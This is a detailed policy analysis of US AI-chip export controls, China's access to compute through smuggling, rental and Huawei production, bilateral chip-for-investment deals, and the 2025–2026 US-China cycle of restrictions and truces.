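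Early signs suggest that the rule is having an effect. Southeast Asia now has spare computing capacity while buyers elsewhere are queuing for chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu is behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could push the release into 2027. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, who said that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the interval between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Both companies, however, have a motive to blame Washington for delays.

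### How much Huawei can make

If smuggling and renting became harder, Chinese companies would depend more on domestic chips, and Huawei makes the most powerful ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is just under 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% using the figures in Epoch AI's range that most favour Huawei.

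IFP's estimate for 2026, cited by the Hudson Institute, is 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei (about 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents) and 6.89 million for the United States (about 23.5 million H100-equivalents). Epoch AI's American figure is close to IFP's, but its estimate for Huawei is 1.6 to 4 times as high.

Memory explains much of the uncertainty. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is what Huawei lacks most, and Epoch AI works out its 2026 production from the memory it can get:

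| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory that Chinese firms can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That projection leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR. Each 950PR is about half as powerful as an H100, so 750,000 of them already equal about 1.6% of Nvidia's 2026 output. The 1% projection is too low if Huawei keeps making such chips, although they are less useful for work that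 has to read a lot of data quickly.

China has also relied on foreign supplies of processors. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. SMIC now has to make more of the processors, using older equipment that fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's equipment does.

More memory alone would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, at a cost of over $40 billion. Even then, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, and its weaker chips would be holding it back nearly as much as the memory shortage. Under a very optimistic forecast for Chinese memory in 2030, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of Nvidia's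 projected output for 2028.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment and other evidence to track its growth from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch projects 141,000 by early 2028. Horinger still has less computing power than the servers in the Supermicro case, and the rented pool that ChinaTalk describes is about 15 times as large as Horinger.

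### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the US export controls on AI chips "a failure" in May 2025. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, and he said the restrictions had given Chinese companies the spirit and government support to develop faster (Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*). Huawei's forecast fits his account, with AI chip revenue rising from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*).

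Nvidia's falling market share is poor evidence of faster Chinese progress, because an export ban would reduce its share even if its rivals made no progress. Revenue is better evidence, but demand for Huawei's newest chip already far exceeds planned production, according to Hindustan Times. The argument also treats two kinds of control as one. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit what Huawei can sell them, and for now the second effect is stronger.

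If American restrictions were driving China to switch to domestic chips, loosening them should have slowed the switch. Washington opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, and in the same month Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the chips, according to the newsletter AI Central. Beijing was evidently pursuing domestic chips whether or not American ones were available. Huang's supporters could answer that Beijing had already learned from years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers, and this rough test can't rule that out.

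His argument is most convincing on software. Nvidia's chips are easier to use than Huawei's, partly because leading laboratories have spent years finding faults in Nvidia's software and pressing for fixes. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei if a shortage of Nvidia chips forced them to. That work hasn't gone far yet. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

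The cost to American companies is better established. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target, and the researchers found no evidence that the suppliers replaced them with new partners at home or in friendly countries. Together, the suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

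These results describe suppliers that struggled to replace lost customers. In 2026, by contrast, Nvidia had other buyers waiting for every advanced chip it could deliver. The Fed study would therefore be a better guide to what the controls would cost Nvidia in a slump than to what they cost it then. The study also offers little evidence on whether Chinese substitutes improved, because its main findings concern American suppliers.

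### Leaky or ineffective?

By IFP's count, China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. About 1 million of these were rented and, if Epoch AI's median estimate is right, about 660,000 were smuggled. More than a third of China's compute therefore came through routes that the controls either banned or failed to cover. That makes the controls leaky, and CNAS concluded that smuggling alone significantly undermines them.

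The controls still leave China with far less compute than the United States. IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or illegally. According to ServerNews, IFP later estimated the actual American advantage in training compute at about 16 times. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers new chips in one year and the second covers capacity already in place, but it suggests that leaks might reduce the American advantage by about half. Buyers also pay more for smuggled chips. Epoch AI notes that restricted chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese buyer gets between half and two-thirds as many for the same money.

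The controls look much weaker when judged by the quality of Chinese models. Epoch AI finds that these have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. The computing power of AI chip sales has been doubling every nine months. At that rate, a sixteenfold gap in compute equals three years of growth, which is far longer than the lag in models. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Leaks in the controls may also have contributed a good deal to the best Chinese models. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China.

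The gap between American and Chinese models may now be widening. The best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 in November on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. The remote-access rule was only days old then, so it can't explain the scores. By that time, American laboratories had tightened their defences against distillation, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method in a way that slightly lowered Chinese scores.

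DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times. DeepSeek's chief executive reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 of them, equal to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips (Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*). Huang's case will look much stronger if V5 comes close to the best American models after training mainly on Huawei's chips. If DeepSeek has to return to Nvidia, as it did with R2, Chinese laboratories will still need the smuggled and rented chips that Washington is trying to cut off.

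## Do chip deals between governments last?

Governments can bargain with the United States for chips unless American rules shut them out. Since 2025 they have offered investment, factories and military support, and the United States has offered licences, lower tariffs or a place in a coalition. Few of these deals are treaties that a court could enforce, so how long they last depends mostly on what each side would lose by abandoning them.

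### Chips for investment in the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. They planned a site near Abu Dhabi for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres, and the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. Reuters reported at the time that the preliminary terms allowed the UAE 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. It looks unlikely to invest the full amount, since $140 billion a year is roughly a quarter of its economic output.

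The first approvals for Gulf companies came in November 2025 and were much smaller. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each buy computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If a GB300 counts as one B300, each company's allowance equals about 119,000 H100s. That is 2.4 times what the AI Diffusion Framework would have allowed a whole country over three years, but about a third of what G42 was reportedly going to get every year.

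G42 also promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain promised not to buy Huawei's equipment. The Saudi crown prince, who was visiting Washington that week, raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). Despite the approval, G42 was still waiting for its first advanced chips in January 2026 and expected them within months, ServerNews reported.

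BIS went much further in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries in the country, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can also receive them without one. The rule does not mention the $1.4 trillion pledge, although BIS cited Emirati investment in the United States worth over $1 trillion.

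BIS also cited the UAE's help in the American war against Iran. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Critics suspect that an investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company also played a part. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser, controls G42. Shortly before President Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

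No other country in the Middle East, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Saudi Arabia pledged nearly as much money as the UAE, and Israel is a much older military partner, so neither money nor military ties alone were enough to get the status.

The UAE's access depends on an American regulation that BIS can amend without notice. Part of that access is also temporary, because G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it or they have become American companies by then. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become one, with mostly American investors.

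The UAE kept its position when BIS tightened its controls in November 2026, because pre-approved buyers there still need no licence, as Holland & Knight note. But BIS's July approvals do not override part 744 of its regulations, which restricts particular uses and users of chips and now includes the new control on remote access. G42 therefore appears to have no special right to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

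Construction has begun near Abu Dhabi, but only on a small part of the planned site. In August 2026 an executive at Khazna, the company building it, said that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and that customers would get the space that year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). A GB300 needs roughly two kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so the two buildings could hold about 100,000, a fifth of one year's reported allowance. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), it was unclear in October how far the work had progressed, and everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

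Iran may do more to delay the Abu Dhabi project than either party to the deal. Its strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April its military named the project as a target in a video. By September the UAE was redesigning the site as a network of smaller ones, with underground facilities and air defences. Each smaller site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and splitting the chips between sites can slow large training runs.

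Emirati companies are also placing chips in the United States. Aleria, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, plans to install 8,640 Nvidia chips there, and later up to 16,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). It also plans to install 28 racks of newer chips in the UAE, or about 2,000 chips if each rack holds 72. These plans fit the UAE's promise to match its data centres with American ones, but Aleria did not present them as part of the government deal.

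### Tariff relief for factories

Taiwan makes the chips, so its main worry is American tariffs. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. In January 2026 Trump used it to impose a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200. He exempted chips for American data centres, but said a broader tariff might follow.

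Washington and Taipei announced a deal the next day. They signed a memorandum on investment in January and a trade agreement in February, both through the unofficial offices that serve as their embassies. The United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and offered Taiwanese chipmakers a tariff-free quota. The size of the quota depends on how much they build in America.

According to the Commerce Department's summary, a company building a plant in the United States can import 2.5 times the plant's planned output free of the chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times once the plant is finished. If the plant will make 100,000 wafers a year, the company can import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a year during construction and 150,000 afterwards. With the plant's own 100,000, the tariff-free supply stays at 250,000, but 40% of it is now made in the United States. Commerce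 Secretary Howard Lutnick also gave 40% as his goal for the share of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States.

A company that wants to keep importing 250,000 under the exemption has to start another plant. The strength of that incentive depends on how much the exemption saves the company in tariffs. The January tariff was so narrow that the exemption mostly protected TSMC from another tariff that Washington had only threatened.

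South Korea and Japan had made their own bargains in 2025, before Washington had set any chip tariff.

| Government | Investment promised | Terms on chip tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | At least $250 billion from companies, plus $250 billion in government credit guarantees | Tariff-free quota linked to new American plants |
| South Korea | $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding | No worse than any later deal that covers at least as much chip trade |
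| Japan | $550 billion by January 2029 | No higher than the lowest rate that any other country gets |

South Korea evidently had Taiwan in mind when it negotiated its clause promising equal terms. But that promise is hard to apply to Taiwan's formula, which is based on factories, and the US government decides whether the terms are equal. Samsung and SK Hynix are both building in the United States, but they cannot be sure that the clause entitles them to Taiwan's multiples.

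The Japanese and South Korean investment memoranda create no legally binding rights. Washington enforces them with tariffs, which it can raise if the money does not come. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean cars and other goods from 15% to 25% because the country's parliament had not yet passed the law to carry out South Korea's side of the deal.

A court ruling can also undermine such a bargain. On 20 February 2026, eight days after Taiwan signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's general tariffs did not authorise any tariffs. The three governments had made their promises partly to lower those tariffs, yet none withdrew in the following weeks. Tariffs imposed under a different law, Section 232, survived, including those on chips and cars, and the three governments probably still feared how Washington could use that law.

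The pledges will take years to fulfill. Japan named its first projects in February 2026, worth about $36 billion, or 7% of its pledge. The largest was a gas power station in Ohio.

### The American AI Exports Program

Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to promote sales of complete AI systems abroad. According to Fudan University, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies led by American firms to submit proposals over 90 days from 1 April 2026. Their packages can include chips, data-centre storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. A "pre-set" consortium must cover every layer and maintain a standing offer to buyers. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a single deal and supplies only what that deal needs.

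The programme does not guarantee any country a set number of chips. A buyer's rights come from its contract with the companies. US government backing may help with approvals and loans, but exporters must still follow American export rules, so BIS can stop shipments to countries for which a licence is required. The first call for proposals closed around the end of June 2026, so it is too early to know whether the resulting deals will last.

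A government would probably find it harder to leave a package deal than a deal for chips alone. A health ministry that buys Nvidia processors can run a Chinese or domestic model on them. If it also buys the model, security software and applications from one American group, it has far more to replace when relations worsen.

American companies risk less, because the buyer's own industry plays little part in the package. The Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies appear ineligible to join the consortia, although some American companies had asked for trusted foreign suppliers to be included. In February 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced an initiative to bring partner countries' companies into American packages. The Commerce Department did not mention the initiative in its guidance the next month.

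### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a coalition for the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. India became its tenth signatory in February 2026, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members in late June, including the European Union, and membership later reached 27. Washington chose many of them for what they could supply. Australia has minerals, Japan and South Korea have chip factories, and the UAE and Qatar have energy and money. Taiwan, the most important supplier, takes part without having signed.

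Pax Silica's founding declaration is non-binding and requires no financial contribution from members, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). The United States has set up a $250 million fund for infrastructure and minerals, about the price of one of ASML's most advanced machines. Signatories get help buying American AI products, which the Atlantic Council calls a "concierge" service, but they get no quota of chips or exemption from licences. A planned scheme called Pax Pass would speed up members' shipments through Panama by approving and checking cargo in advance.

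On 15 November 2026 ten members also signed the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on broad descriptions of the technologies and infrastructure that need protection, called protecting them "a shared endeavor", and resolved to set up working groups. They proposed five groups, on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and security, and discussed what these could deliver over six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The declaration does not require signatories to adopt export controls, supply a partner in a shortage or warn the others before restricting trade.

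The ten signatories were the ten countries that were members in February. None of the later members, including Germany and the Netherlands, signed. This is weak evidence that they were reluctant, since the occasion was a retreat for founding members.

Signing the Pax Silica declaration gave Singapore little protection. The day after it signed, BIS released the rule that requires a licence for chips going there. By 26 November Nvidia had halted chip shipments to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). The halt may prove short, but Pax Silica gives Singapore no way to appeal. Singapore can send BIS a comment on the rule by 19 January 2027, the deadline Morrison Foerster gives for the general public. The same rule disrupted chip designers in Israel, which had also signed the declaration.

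### The Dutch join while fighting a bill

A government can join Pax Silica in the middle of a dispute with Washington because the coalition requires so little of its members. The Netherlands had attended the coalition's summit but declined to sign, despite repeated American requests. In June 2026 its foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, announced on a visit to Washington that the country would join. He was also there to lobby against the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would force allies to match American controls on chipmaking machines.

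The bill mainly targets ASML, particularly its deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. These are older than its EUV machines, and China is an important market for them. According to IO+, the United States wants to limit servicing as well as sales. A sales ban would stop Chinese chipmakers from buying more of the machines, and without servicing, the ones they already have could gradually stop working.

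The Dutch government already restricts some of ASML's exports, but it objects to losing control over that decision. American officials who want a tighter rule now have to persuade the Dutch, who can refuse or ask for something in return. Under the MATCH Act, Washington could impose the restriction itself. Trust was already low. The week before the Netherlands joined, Lutnick told ASML that American officials feared one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML answered that it had never shipped one there.

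Joining gave the Dutch another place to argue their case but did not settle the dispute. Their main leverage is ASML, because chip plants in Arizona and Texas cannot expand without its EUV machines. The United States has leverage too, because ASML relies on American parts, including light sources from ASML's own plant in San Diego. Each country could seriously harm the other, and that probably did more than any declaration to keep them negotiating.

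### What makes a deal hard to leave

A side that has already invested under a deal can lose bargaining power. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain". A government offers generous terms to attract a mine or a factory, then demands more once the owner can no longer move it. TSMC is exposed to this in Arizona because it cannot move its plants to Taiwan if Washington cuts its tariff-free quota.

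A deal is safer if both sides have something to lose, an arrangement that the economist Oliver Williamson compared to an exchange of hostages. The deal between the United States and the UAE comes close to this. Emirati investors hold assets that the US government could freeze, and the UAE's data centres will need American chips for years. American companies are committing equipment and their customers' computing work to Abu Dhabi, and the US military values Emirati support.

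American investment gives a host country less protection, however, if Washington can cut off local companies and keep supplying American ones. Singapore is the regional base for many American technology companies, which should have made it hard for Washington to impose restrictions there. BIS avoided much of that difficulty by exempting American-owned buyers from the new licence requirement. It had already treated American and local companies differently in the UAE, where G42's approval expires in April but Microsoft's has no end date. This gives G42 a reason to become American, as it plans to, although the change would leave the UAE with less control over its main AI company.

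Vague deals also tend to last, because their members have few obligations to break. Pax Silica, which placed hardly any obligations on its members, kept growing through a year of tariffs, new licence requirements and the Dutch dispute.

These conclusions rest on about half a dozen deals, all less than two years old and made under one American president. The UAE is the clearest example of a country whose chip terms survived a round of tightening. But it had offered investment, fought in a war and done business with the president's family, so nobody can tell which of these protected it. None of the deals has yet been through a change of administration. The AI Diffusion Framework has, and the new administration abandoned it within four months.

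## Do American and Chinese restrictions spiral or settle into a truce?

The most important deal for the division of chips is the trade truce that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. It followed three years in which China repeatedly answered American restrictions with its own. Some observers think each round gave both governments new ways to put pressure on the other, and that the truce is a pause before they use them. Others think each side found that it depended on something its rival controlled, and that this forced both to back down.

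### From licences to a ban

China responded mildly at first to the American chip controls of October 2022. It started its WTO case that December, and in 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. Manufacturers use gallium in radar, power electronics and some specialised chips. China produces 99% of the world's primary supply, according to *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, an analysis by Hart and Funaiole for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Exporters had to tell the Chinese commerce ministry who would use the metal and for what. The ministry approved most applications at first, so the licences did little immediate harm, but Beijing learned which foreign companies depended on Chinese gallium.

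On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS issued its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China's commerce ministry announced that it would now in principle reject applications to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also ordered stricter checks on graphite and banned sales of dual-use goods to American military users. China had never before named a single country as the target of such a ban.

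The sums were small. The world uses less than a thousand tonnes of gallium a year, which would cost under $1.9 billion even at the record price of April 2026. Nvidia earned more than that from licensed chip sales to China in a single quarter. But a buyer who cannot replace a cheap material may lose far more than the material costs. China used this advantage on a much larger scale the following spring.

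### Rare earths and the rule on subsidiaries

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. China mines about 70% of them, does 90% of the refining and makes 93% of the magnets, according to *Divide and Rule?*, a briefing for the research group Global Trade Alert (Evenett 2026). On 4 April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them.

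These controls applied to every country. Some manufacturers had only about a week's supply of magnets. Suzuki stopped making one model in Japan, and Indian carmakers cut production. Washington negotiated a 90-day truce to restart exports, and the two sides reached another deal in June. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* said at the time that this deal would probably be temporary.

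The truce broke down within four months. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which would have added thousands of Chinese businesses to the blacklist. On 9 October China announced that it would license some exports from other countries as well as its own. A foreign company would have needed Chinese approval to export a magnet if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the magnet's value. A $50 magnet made in Germany would have reached that threshold with five cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium.

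China had in effect copied the American foreign direct product rule. Its regime could also have covered chips. Evenett cites an assessment that even a processor made in an American plant for an American laboratory might have needed Beijing's permission. The American rule targeted Chinese companies, but the Chinese one could have affected manufacturers almost anywhere, so China's response was clearly broader. The regime was so detailed that Beijing had probably drafted it earlier and waited for a suitable moment to use it.

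Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Three weeks later, in Busan, China suspended its October export controls for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for the same period. Washington also halved its 20% tariff over fentanyl, and China appeared to agree to resume buying American soybeans. The talks left China's access to Nvidia chips unresolved, according to Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*.

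### How a dispute over Nexperia stopped car production

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use throughout a vehicle's electronics. These are not AI chips, but the case shows how a dispute over one company can stop factories in countries that have no part in it. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and has belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech since 2018. Wingtech had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the American rule on subsidiaries threatened Nexperia too.

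In late September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a Cold War-era law to take control of Nexperia. The government feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and the founder of Wingtech, would move the company's knowledge and production out of Europe. Zhang was also accused of placing large orders with another company he owned. In October an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes suspended him and put an administrator in charge of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reports that Zhang's lawyer later told the court about Project Rainbow, a plan other executives had not heard of, in which Nexperia explored selling its European factories to reduce the risk of an American blacklisting.

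China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips. The Dutch government controlled the headquarters, but about 70% of the company's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan that packages and tests the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The block also affected carmakers from countries that had done nothing to provoke it. Japan's Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Germany's Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

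Beijing lifted the block after the Busan meeting, and in November the Dutch government gave up control as a "show of goodwill". Both governments had withdrawn their measures within about two months, but the company did not recover. Its Chinese arm declared itself independent, and the Dutch headquarters stopped sending it wafers. In March 2026 the headquarters disabled the office accounts of its Chinese staff, and China's commerce ministry warned of another worldwide chip shortage, according to ARY News' *China warns of global chip shortages as Nexperia dispute escalates again* (2026).

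By September, Nexperia's Chinese arm had rebuilt its own supply chain and restarted the Dongguan plant. Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are looking for investors. Wingtech says these officials proposed separating the Chinese business from the rest, but the officials deny planning this (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

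A government can withdraw an export ban in a day, but companies that have found new suppliers and sued their old partners may never go back to working with those partners. A truce can end the restrictions and still leave supply chains more divided than they were before the restrictions began.

### What the truce delivered

Washington and Beijing described the Busan terms differently. The White House wrote that China's new general licences amounted to the "de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". China's notice on gallium, published about a week later, only suspended the December 2024 ban for a year and did not mention the 2023 licensing requirement. China also kept the rare earth licensing it introduced in April 2025. The general licences last for one year, set a volume for each customer and mostly help established buyers.

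The terms also set no quantities. In September 2026 American officials said that China had carried out about two-thirds of its commitments on rare earths, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the South Korean news agency Newspim. China denies any breach, and neither side can prove its case without an agreed tonnage.

Magnets are the best measure of what arrived, because trade in them varies much less from month to month than trade in the metals. China sent the United States an average of 479 tonnes a month in the first half of 2026, down from 586 tonnes in 2022 to 2024, according to The Business Times' *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026). MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that August shipments fell 20% from July to 512 tonnes, which implies about 640 tonnes in July. Including those two months raises the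 2026 average to about 503 tonnes, still 14% below the 2022 to 2024 average.

Evenett compared China's magnet exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the average for the same months in the four previous years. Worldwide shipments were 25% above that average. Shipments to Japan were 50% above it and those to the European Union 36% above, but those to the United States were 9% below. Evenett suspects a policy of divide and rule, though he warns that demand also affects shipments. American tariffs make Chinese magnets more expensive, so some American companies may have switched to buying assembled parts such as motors, and the customs figures leave out the magnets inside those.

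The raw materials are much scarcer than the magnets. A year after Busan, American imports of rare earths were nearly 75% below their earlier level, according to a CSIS analysis summarised in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). Aircraft-engine makers need yttrium for heat-resistant coatings. China sent the United States 17 tons of it between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the controls (CSIS, *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*). Smith (2026) reported in *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* that shipments rose in July 2026.

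At the end of September 2026, dysprosium oxide, an ingredient of heat-resistant magnets, cost about 16 times as much in Europe as in China, according to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). Some of that gap came from American buyers stocking up before the Pentagon bans purchases of magnets with Chinese content in January 2027. Japan received no dysprosium oxide from China in 2026, although it received unusually large quantities of magnets. Beijing seems more willing to sell finished magnets than the ingredients that would let other countries make their own.

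China's exports of unworked gallium fell 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Hart and Funaiole consider several explanations, including a backlog of permit applications, concern about military uses, help for Chinese manufacturers and a wish to keep leverage. A backlog alone would not explain why AXT, a company that makes materials for chips, had received permits to supply customers in Asia and Europe but none for gallium arsenide bound for the United States.

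Under the truce, magnets kept reaching American factories at a reduced rate, but normal trade in the materials used to make them did not resume. China got more of what it had asked for than the United States did, since the rule on subsidiaries remains suspended.

### Three summits and a new chip rule

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing summit, the White House said only that China would address American concerns about shortages of certain rare earths. It no longer mentioned eliminating China's export controls, and Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) interpreted this as tacit acceptance of China's licensing system.

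In September the two presidents extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. They also agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods, and agreed in principle to explore a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They have not put the tariff cuts into effect.

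Meanwhile, China was preparing controls on AI itself. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Some of them involve models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk.

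The draft would give Beijing a licensing power over AI much like the one Washington has over chips. Its immediate effect looks small because the best-known Chinese models are openly available. That could change if other countries came to rely on running Chinese models and Chinese laboratories then stopped releasing their strongest ones.

A month later, BIS issued its rule on remote access, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another foreign leader as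 president, and the Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips. That week, Trump told Fox News that the United States might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

On 24 November China extended its suspension of the minerals ban, which was due to end on 27 November, to 27 January 2027. The older licensing requirements and the ban on sales to American military users remain in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA (2026).

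More restrictions followed within days. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. That matches the level the two sides had already agreed, but the administration warned that it could double the rate if talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. On 30 November China announced that exporters of certain legged robots, and of related parts and software, would need licences from 29 December.

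The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the robot controls as a tit-for-tat response to US restrictions on some foreign robots in July. China's commerce ministry cites military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal (Xinhua, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*, 2026). Neither explanation ties the robot controls to the chip rule, so as of 5 December China had still not carried out the countermeasures it threatened on 17 November.

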